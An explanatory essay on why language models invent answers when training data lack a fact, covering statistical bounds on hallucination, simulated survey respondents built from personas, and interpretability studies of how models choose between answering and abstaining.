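# Why language models invent answers when they lack data, and what this does to simulated survey respondents

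## What a language model and a simulated respondent are

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Developers fit it to an enormous body of writing, called the training data. When asked about something the training data do not cover, a model will often answer as fluently and specifically as if they did, which researchers call hallucination. Since the early 2020s, social scientists, pollsters and market researchers have put survey questions to language models, instructing them to answer as a person with a given age, sex, party and other traits would. Hallucination is harder to spot in these simulated respondents because an invented opinion does not look wrong.

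In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt told the model to reply with a day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles with three different years (2002, 2005 and 2007), all of them wrong. None of the models searched the web, so each answer came from what the model had learned in training.

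### From text to answer

A model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability given the tokens so far, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the words "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is unlikely. After "Can you eat", the order reverses. The program draws one of the probable tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different attempts. If the model had learned Kalai's birthday, it would have put nearly all its probability on one date. Its three different answers suggest that it spread the probability over many dates.

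Language models are trained in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to text and produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to act as an assistant. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the same research, points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A model can still learn to spell from fluent examples because spelling follows rules, but no rule would let it work out a person's birthday. Post-training then uses example answers, ratings and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Developers often hope to reduce hallucination at this stage.

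Training data also stop at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. For GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Argyle and colleagues used, the text ended in 2019. A model has information about later events only if newer text reaches it another way, such as through the prompt or a web search.

### Hallucination and abstention

The word "hallucination" has changed its meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. It now has two common meanings. Some researchers use it for a plausible but false statement, and others for a statement that neither the training data nor the prompt supports, whether or not it is true.

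*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes reserving "hallucination" for statements that lack support in the relevant source, which may be the training data or a document in the prompt. Its examples show where the two senses of the word differ. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. A model that describes the unusual novels on sale at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, hallucinates in either sense. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and the question is what the document says, "Paris" is a hallucination, even though Paris did host the Games.

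Judging a model against its training data is difficult because outsiders seldom know what the data contain. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) raises this problem for the standard quiz benchmarks, because nobody has generally established that the training text held the answers. To get around it, Bang and colleagues draw some questions from Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data of most advanced models, and base others on made-up things that no text describes. For most purposes, one definition can cover both senses of hallucination, namely a plausible but false or unfounded statement that a model presents as true.

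Instead of guessing, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer or saying it does not know. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts replies into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and ranks errors as worse than abstentions. Under the grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), "I can't say" counts as an abstention, and so does a reply that points out what is wrong with the question. An answer that accepts the question as written and shows no doubt does not count. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 datasets that include questions a model may have reason to abstain from, such as those with unknown answers, false premises, outdated information or room for subjective interpretation. Abstaining keeps invented content out of a reply, but it does not give the person asking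 the information they needed.

### Language models as survey respondents

Surveys of people have become hard to carry out. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) say in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. They write for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. Tewari, in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, mentions a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. A far cheaper alternative is a simulated respondent, a language model prompted to answer as a described person would. The description is called its persona. By changing the persona and letting the model's random sampling vary the replies, a researcher can produce 10,000 respondents from one model.

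Argyle and colleagues were among the first to test this at scale. They took thousands of real participants in American surveys, wrote a short first-person backstory for each, and had GPT-3 answer based on it. They called the result a silicon sample. In the best-known of their three studies, the participants came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and the backstories gave up to ten attributes, including race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. The researchers recorded the probability GPT-3 gave each candidate's name as the ending of the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". They scored these simulated answers against the votes the ANES participants had reported, which served as the human benchmark.

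The reasoning behind the method fits in one line. Write V for a vote and B for a person's background:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The mix of backgrounds in GPT-3's training data, P(B), differs from the electorate's because people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. A silicon sample replaces it with the mix in a representative survey. The other term, P(V | B), which describes how people of a given background vote, still comes entirely from the model. Argyle and colleagues state that the method works only as long as the model gets this term right. If the training data contain nothing about how a group feels about some question, reweighting cannot help, and the model will still return a probability.

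Pollsters distinguish the topline, the percentage giving each answer in the whole sample, from subgroup results, the same percentages within a group such as young adults. The study includes results of both kinds. "Agreement" below is the proportion of cases in which the candidate GPT-3 gave the higher probability was the one the matching human reported.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
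| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican share, ANES | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Agreement, whole sample | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Agreement, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

For a model of 2020 these are striking numbers, and Argyle and colleagues took the last column as a sign that GPT-3 might, with the right backstories, reach beyond its training data, which ended before the 2020 election. The table leaves room for doubt. The backstories already contained party and ideology, which settle most Americans' votes in any year. Among independents, where party settles little, agreement in 2020 was close to a coin toss. The topline error was also largest that year, at six points, and it ran the wrong way: Trump's share rose by four points between 2016 and 2020 in the silicon sample and fell by more than six in the human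 one. (Two of the ten attributes were unavailable for 2020, so the cutoff may not be the whole reason.)

GPT-3 also did well in the other two studies. In one, human raters read four-word descriptions of Republicans and Democrats and judged 61.7 percent of the human-written lists to be human, against 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. In the other, GPT-3 predicted a participant's answer to one question from their answers to eleven others, and the associations between questions were about as strong as in the human data. Argyle and colleagues expected GPT-3 to match distributions rather than individuals. They also expected researchers to use such models before human data exist, or without them, once somebody has shown that a model is faithful on the topic.

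Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, counts several sought-after start-ups and hundreds of research papers now based on this idea, and remains baffled by the enthusiasm. Many current versions use digital twins, simulated respondents each built from one real person's earlier answers or interview. The Pew Research Center, which conducts large surveys of Americans, tested such twins. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that they estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

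### Three kinds of missing data

Training data can lack a fact because hardly anyone wrote it down. Examples include most people's birthdays, Kalai's among them, the opening hours of a village shop, and the titles of obscure dissertations. These facts exist, and a person with access to the right record could quickly look them up.

Training data can also lack an event because it happened after the cutoff. The 2024 Olympics were among the most heavily reported events that year, but a model with a 2023 cutoff has no data on who won. Again there is one right answer, which a news article or more recent training data would supply.

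Finally, the data can lack a spread of opinion because nobody has measured it. Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre and wants to know what share of its residents would accept the charge, overall and by age group. No document contains the answer, since no one has asked the residents. A model may be able to put together a credible resident from general arguments about such charges on the internet, but those arguments don't show what share of the city's residents hold each view. For a survey about last week's news, the model lacks data on both the event and the public's reaction to it.

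A birth certificate can show that a guessed birthday is wrong, but there is no record to check for a simulated resident who opposes the charge because of the cost of commuting. Some real resident surely holds that opinion. Liu and colleagues classify each claim in an output as true, false or unknown against a stated reference, and they count the output as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. On the most natural reading, an opinion attributed to a person who does not exist would be "unknown", and so would each of a thousand such opinions. Together, though, the thousand opinions imply a claim about the city, such as that 70 percent of residents oppose the charge, and that claim can be false.

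*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) gives an example. Doudkin, who works at a company called Minds AI Labs, gave language models 500 American personas, each made of four attributes, and asked which of a list of life events applied to them. On two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1 percent of real respondents. Nearly four in five Americans report no emergency room visit, so each reply is believable on its own, and a reader could check all 500 one at a time without finding a mistake. The same happened with opinions. On two of three models, no simulated German named immigration among the country's most important issues, compared with 23 percent of real Germans. Doudkin does not treat the zeros as a formal statistical test, because many of the 500 personas share the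 same four attributes and the same prompt tends to produce the same reply.

Knowledge questions can hide the error in the same way. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had models play the members of a crowd guessing at obscure quantities. With several recent models, most of the simulated participants gave the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660 degrees centigrade. That answer is correct, but most people in an ordinary crowd would not give it, so the simulated crowd misrepresents real people.

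Checking simulated respondents individually requires a real counterpart for each, and *RADIUS* (2026), a proposal for scoring survey simulations, notes that such one-to-one pairs are rarely available. Even with a pair, a wrong prediction is hardly a fault in the model if the real person is atypical. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) examined the ANES voters whom models predicted worst and reports that many had voted against what their other attributes would suggest.

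Matching individuals is also the wrong target for a poll. Suppose 60 percent of the people who fit a persona favour a policy and 40 percent oppose it. A model that always answers "favour" matches 60 percent of them, but the simulated poll shows unanimous support. If the model instead answers "favour" at random 60 percent of the time, the poll reproduces the group's split exactly, but the answers match only 52 percent of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) shows, using 340 real respondents, that a prompt can improve agreement with individuals while making the overall distribution worse.

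Researchers therefore score the distribution of answers. A common measure is the mean absolute error, which is the gap between the simulated and human percentages for each answer option, averaged over the options. If the silicon sample puts support for the charge at 30 percent and opposition at 70, and a human survey finds 45 and 55, the error is 15 percentage points. Researchers can also check only whether the options are in the right order, as they are in this example. *RADIUS* finds that getting the order right is generally easier than getting the percentages right.

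All of these scores need a human benchmark. An election eventually produces a count of ballots, and Recht sees nothing wrong with forecasting it from a model, without talking to anyone. No such count exists for the share of residents who would accept a charge today. Tewari compares a survey to a thermometer, which we wouldn't replace with a device that estimates the temperature by consulting an AI model. Surveys are somewhat less reliable than this comparison suggests, given how few people answer them, but without some human answers to the same question, we can't tell whether a silicon sample's proportions are right or invented.

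## Why training on text leads to invented answers

Training text contains many false statements, and models repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training text well will still produce errors even if the text is entirely true. Their proof applies to any program that learns a probability distribution over text, whatever its internal design. They compare the task of writing a true statement with that of recognising one.

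### The Is-It-Valid test

The proof concerns models that are good but not perfect at the task of pretraining, which is to give each possible text the probability with which it occurs. A model that does this task badly can still avoid all errors, for example by answering everything with "I don't know" or by reciting random documents from an error-free training set. A model that matched the probabilities exactly would also make no errors, but learning them exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

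Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E. If Mia Holdner was born on 1 April, a sentence giving that date as her birthday belongs to V, and the same sentence with any other date belongs to E. "I don't know" also belongs to V. The symbols |V| and |E| stand for the number of strings in each set. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The base model's distribution, p̂, approximates p. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the strings in E.

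Now imagine a test in which each item is a single string, and the task is to label it valid or invalid. Half the items are valid strings, appearing as often as they do in the training text. The other half are random errors, all equally likely. A base model can take this Is-It-Valid test without any extra training, because it already gives every string a probability. If p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, the string x counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. (The threshold is the probability each error would get if a model divided all its probability equally among the errors.) The share of items that the model labels wrongly is err_iiv. One inequality links the two error rates:

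err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of strings above the threshold. It is the absolute difference between how often the model produces such strings and how often they occur in the training text.

The proof deals separately with wrong labels above and below the threshold. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. So the share of these errors in the model's output is at least twice their share in the test.

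Below the threshold, only valid strings are mislabeled. Suppose these strings make up a share m of the training text. Valid strings make up half the test, so these contribute m/2 to err_iiv, or m after doubling. The model must also give strings below the threshold a total probability within δ of m. Little of that can go to valid strings, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least m − |V|/|E| − δ, goes to errors. Combining the results for strings above and below the threshold gives the inequality.

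The ratio of valid strings to errors, |V|/|E|, is usually small. For one person's birthday, there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005.

### Why δ measures miscalibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. The term δ measures how far a model departs from a weak version of this property, tested at a single threshold. If strings above the threshold make up 70 percent of what a model writes but only 60 percent of the training text, δ is 0.1, and the model has put too much probability on them.

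Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, which is high when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale everything to sum to one. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss at s = 1 equals δ in magnitude. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss, so the model can still be improved easily. A small δ does not mean the model is accurate, since one that gives every string the same probability also has a δ of zero.

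OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The probabilities the base model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

### Facts without a pattern

The inequality matters only when valid strings are hard to recognise. A good model recognises misspellings and seldom writes them, but it has no rule for working out birthdays. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by assuming that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question.

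Consider a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. Suppose the model labels k of the 365 possible dates as valid. The true date could equally be any of them, so the model wrongly rejects it with probability (365 − k)/365. It wrongly accepts a random wrong date with an average probability of k/365. The test contains equal numbers of true and wrong dates, so the expected share of wrong labels is

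½ × (365 − k)/365 + ½ × k/365 = ½

whatever k is. The model does no better than a coin toss. Doubling one half gives 1, so if the text always states a date for people of this kind, the model's error rate on them is at least about 1 − 0.005 − δ. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the year has a δ of zero and is wrong 364 times in 365.

Facts absent from the training text are the extreme case. A model can in principle memorise a birthday that appears only once, and large models seldom get Einstein's wrong. But if a birthday never appears, a larger model or longer training on the same text cannot help, because the text is equally consistent with every date. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues imagine someone picking the missing dates at random after training, which does not change the model.

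### Estimating what the text leaves out

To get an error rate for birthdays in general, we need to know how often a question will be about a birthday missing from the training text. We can't count the missing birthdays directly, but we can estimate their share with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose an archivist reads 1,000 birthday notices drawn at random from a large archive, and 200 of them name a person who appears in none of the others. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next notice will name someone new, which statisticians call the missing mass, as 200/1,000, or 20 percent. The reasoning is that a notice picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20 percent chance of naming someone who doesn't appear in the other 999, since this is true of exactly 200 notices. The estimate's typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N,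 where N is the number of notices read.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data through the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Replies of "I don't know" do not count as appearances. For arbitrary facts, they prove that with a probability of at least 99 percent

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

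where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. They also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, so the lower bound can't be improved by much. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday examples are singletons and δ is zero. With 364 wrong dates per person, the formulas give these limits:

| Birthday examples in training | Lowest possible error rate | Highest error rate of the constructed model |
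|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With enough data, then, a calibrated base model errs on at least about 20 percent of birthday questions. The errors fall on people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. The singletons are used only to estimate how often such people come up, and the model could have memorised all of the singletons' birthdays. The figure also assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training text. The error rate would be lower for someone who asks only about film stars and far higher for someone who asks about their neighbours.

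Adding honest abstentions to the training text does not solve the problem, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*. If writers say "I don't know" to a certain question 10 percent of the time, the constructed model does the same. The other 90 percent of the time, it picks a random date if the true one is absent from its training data. It has learned how often writers abstain, which doesn't depend on what its own training data lack.

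### The earlier result and a test of it

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the first version of the singleton bound, which did not cover prompts or abstentions. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A model that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" on a phone keyboard is useful because people often type that. But if the same model writes such sentences by itself, nearly all of them will be false. If half of all posts about who ate what appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model will invent about half of the posts of this kind that it writes.

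Adding more text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple models that predict each item only from the one before it. They used 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As they raised the share of facts appearing only once (the singleton rate) from 0 to 100 percent, hallucination rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The slope is about half what the singleton rate alone would suggest. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration rose too.

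Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a small part of the training data, sometimes only 5 percent. Hallucination fell by up to 40 percent, as the theory allows. They also found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and data. The singleton rate therefore predicts which subjects will produce more invented answers better than it predicts the exact number.

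### Why the form survives when the content is missing

A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday still writes a well-formed date. Every birthday in the training text helps it learn what a date looks like and where it goes in a sentence, but it can learn the right date only from text about that person. Similarly, it can learn which words are common in dissertation titles from thousands of examples, but those examples don't contain the title of the particular obscure dissertation it is asked about.

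Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed the two kinds of learning at separate stages of training. They trained small language models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthdate, birthplace, university and employer. The models first learned how common each value was across the whole population. Their performance then stalled at the level of an ideal model with no information about individuals, and it stalled for longer when the biographies covered more people. The models began to connect particular names with particular attributes only after this stage. A stalled model could give a believable birthplace for anyone, but it would be right only by chance.

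Once the models began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people they had never encountered. Given an unfamiliar name, a calibrated model would spread its probability over many dates, but these models put too much of it on a few. The theorem doesn't predict this, so invented answers can be more confident than the statistics of missing facts require.

Even a calibrated model can produce answers that sound certain. If it gives each of 365 dates the same probability and sampling picks 15 June, its answer will state that date without indicating that the other 364 were equally likely.

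### Errors with other causes

Models also make errors when their training data contain the information they need. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. The model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters, and a related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly. The Is-It-Valid inequality covers such errors too, because a poorly suited model mislabels strings, but the singleton rate is irrelevant to them.

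Invented references are harder to explain this way. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so few real references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* article that references have still been a prominent source of hallucinations, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. An invented reference may therefore result from poor storage rather than missing data.

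One way to investigate a wrong answer is to rephrase the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a confident error a semantic illusion if at least one equivalent wording corrects it, and a confabulation if none does. The classification becomes stable after about ten paraphrases. If a paraphrase produces the right answer, the model had the information all along. If none does, the model may lack the fact, although a model that has firmly learned a falsehood would behave the same way.

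Liu and colleagues make the related criticism that calibration and abstention help, but neither corrects a model whose internal picture of the world is wrong. This seems right to me, since abstaining when confidence is low can't catch an error that the model makes with high confidence. But the criticism doesn't affect the argument about absent facts, where the model has no picture to correct.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

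Kalai and colleagues say that invented answers are inevitable only for base models. Their lower bound on errors holds for any model, but it becomes uninformative when δ is large. For example, if the training text states a date 90 percent of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10 percent, a model that always says "I don't know" has a δ of 0.9, and the bound falls below zero. A more useful system that also avoids inventing answers is a program that has a calculator and a database of answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can move a model in this direction by shifting probability from guesses to abstentions, although Kalai and colleagues argue that common ways of grading models work against this.

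Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a departure from calibration does not necessarily prevent hallucination. They measure how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, and call this its innovation rate. If true statements are rare and the training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true, nearly all of this probability goes to false ones. A badly calibrated model that keeps producing new statements therefore still hallucinates, and a larger training set alone cannot prevent this. The model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, as long as "I don't know" occurs in the training data, because that answer is then not a new statement.

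Limited memory makes it hard for a model to abstain at the right moments. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model with limited memory that has seen every relevant fact and only has to tell these facts from falsehoods. They prove that it uses its memory most efficiently by giving high confidence to all the facts and some falsehoods. By their formula, a model that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of falsehoods needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1 percent of falsehoods takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting 0.1 percent takes about 10. At 1 percent, the model would accept three or four of the 365 possible birthdays of an unknown person as facts.

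A model could save memory by forgetting some facts instead, but it would then refuse questions it might have answered. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern of errors in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on book identification numbers. Their result is consistent with the claim that a model can avoid all errors by abstaining, but it means that a model with limited memory must balance invented answers against needless refusals to remain useful. Looking facts up in an external source avoids this limit because the model no longer has to store them.

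Researchers have also used the theory of computation to argue that hallucination is inevitable, proving that any language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result but show that those inputs can have a tiny total probability if there is enough good training data. This is reassuring about hallucination in general, but not about facts missing from the training data, because for those facts there isn't enough data. Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, also study how often errors occur, in an abstract setting where a generator may make infinitely many errors while the proportion of errors falls to zero.

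*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) treats hallucinations as a by-product of the ability to generalise, and compares them to optical illusions. The comparison fits a base model, which fills a gap with whatever usually goes there. It does not rule out a system that checks its answers before replying and withholds some of them. Even with such a check, some real questions would have no answer that a model could find, which is why Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's summary that accuracy will never reach 100 percent.

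### How far the argument applies to opinions

Opinions follow patterns, unlike birthdays. Knowing a person's party, for example, makes their vote much easier to predict. Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from rules. They see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on systematic facts. Opinions lie somewhere between the two. The singleton bound assumes that the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another, which is false of political views. Counting the opinions that appear once in the training data would therefore not give a minimum error rate for a silicon sample.

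The division into valid strings and errors also fails when people who fit the same persona disagree. If some support a congestion charge and others oppose it, both replies are valid and the set of errors, E, is empty. We could count only one real person's answer as valid, but matching individuals is the wrong goal for a poll. For a poll we want calibration, provided that the model matches the population and not just the people who write on the internet.

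The way pretraining fills gaps carries over to opinions. A base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including answers to questions that no one in its training text has discussed. If a person's birthday is missing from that text, the model can do no better than spread the probability over the calendar. If an opinion is missing, it can draw on what similar people wrote about similar subjects, such as drivers' complaints about charges in other cities. Its answer may therefore be close to the truth, but the theorem sets no limit on how close or how far off it will be.

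The model's accuracy probably depends on how strong the pattern is in the training text, which would explain why GPT-3 matched strong partisans much better than pure independents in Argyle and colleagues' study.

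## How a model decides between answering and saying it does not know

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can still run like a base model if the prompt isn't formatted as a conversation. It then completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it has no information about anyone of that name. When a user asks the same model in conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens inside the model in both cases.

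### Features and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to the values in that list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

A single number in the list is often hard to interpret, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that appear in recognisable circumstances. One feature may be active when the text is about Texas, and another when a sentence expresses doubt. Researchers find features by training a second network to rebuild the model's numbers from a few patterns at a time, chosen from a large stock. Lindsey and colleagues used a stock of 30 million patterns.

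A feature that is active whenever a model declines to answer may still play no part in causing the refusal. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen or weaken the feature while the model runs on the same question and see whether the reply changes. In the simplest version, they replace the list of numbers x with x + αd, where d is the feature's pattern and α sets the size of the change.

### An unknown name and a half-known name

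In Haiku, features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which lead to openings such as "I apologize". The model therefore declines by default. When it is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name also activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. Features related to sport promote naming a sport, but nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so the model declines.

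If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

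When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name activated the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. The model then produced a likely title for a researcher in his field. When the researchers substantially weakened the "known" features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, whose name did not activate those features.

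The mechanism thus responds to how familiar a name is, which only roughly indicates whether the model has learned the particular fact. This may explain why models invented titles for Kalai's dissertation, since his name appears on many papers but the dissertation is obscure.

Strengthening the "unknown name" features unexpectedly failed to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. The Karpathy case shows one way invented answers can arise, but not how often they arise that way.

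### The same features in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found such features in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four kinds of entity, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. The main "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma is also active for altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

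Strengthening this feature made the smaller Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing its pattern from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Both effects were weaker in the two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the feature interferes with recall. Certain attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, retrieve the facts associated with a name. When the "unknown" feature is strong, these heads take less information from the name.

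These features came from the base model, yet they affected refusals in the assistant built from it. Pretraining apparently teaches a model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training links that distinction to refusing. This would explain how a model can write "Pickleball" even if it has classified the name as unfamiliar.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Many questions have no answer for reasons unrelated to an unfamiliar name. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that decide between answering and abstaining on such questions. They tested ten assistant models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three collections and set half aside for testing:

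- KUQ includes questions with no settled answer, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with a passage, which in some cases doesn't contain the answer.
- MuSiQue has questions that need several documents, and in the unanswerable cases one of the documents is missing.

Just before a model writes its first token, every candidate token has a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among 17 that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient":

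Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain)

A positive margin Δ means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81 percent of the time (an AUROC of about 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5). But the margin was still positive for 27 percent of unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11 percent for the larger Qwen to 41 percent for the smaller Gemma.

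To locate the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components. For each model, they picked 72 to 87 promising components and gave each a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They first tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued the tuning twice, once with a pressure pushing every dial up and once with a pressure pushing every dial down. The dials of unimportant components moved with the pressure. They called a component commitment-promoting if its dial stayed up against downward pressure, and abstention-promoting if its dial stayed down against upward pressure. They kept components that had the same role in at least eight of ten runs.

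The resulting circuit contained between 2.0 and 11.8 percent of a model's components, with a median of 5.2 percent. By itself, it gave the right sign of Δ in 88 percent of cases. The push towards answering built up over the first 80 percent of the layers, even when the model eventually declined. After that point, the margin fell sharply in the cases that ended in refusal. When a model wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90 percent of the way through the layers, and the later fall was too small to reverse it.

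Strengthening the components threefold had these average effects:

| Components strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The interventions changed how readily the models answered, but each reduced one error, either answering unanswerable questions or refusing answerable ones, by about as much as it increased the other. At extreme strengths, multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 100 or more nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but the models still answered about 26 percent of unanswerable questions when the abstention-promoting components were multiplied by 1,000.

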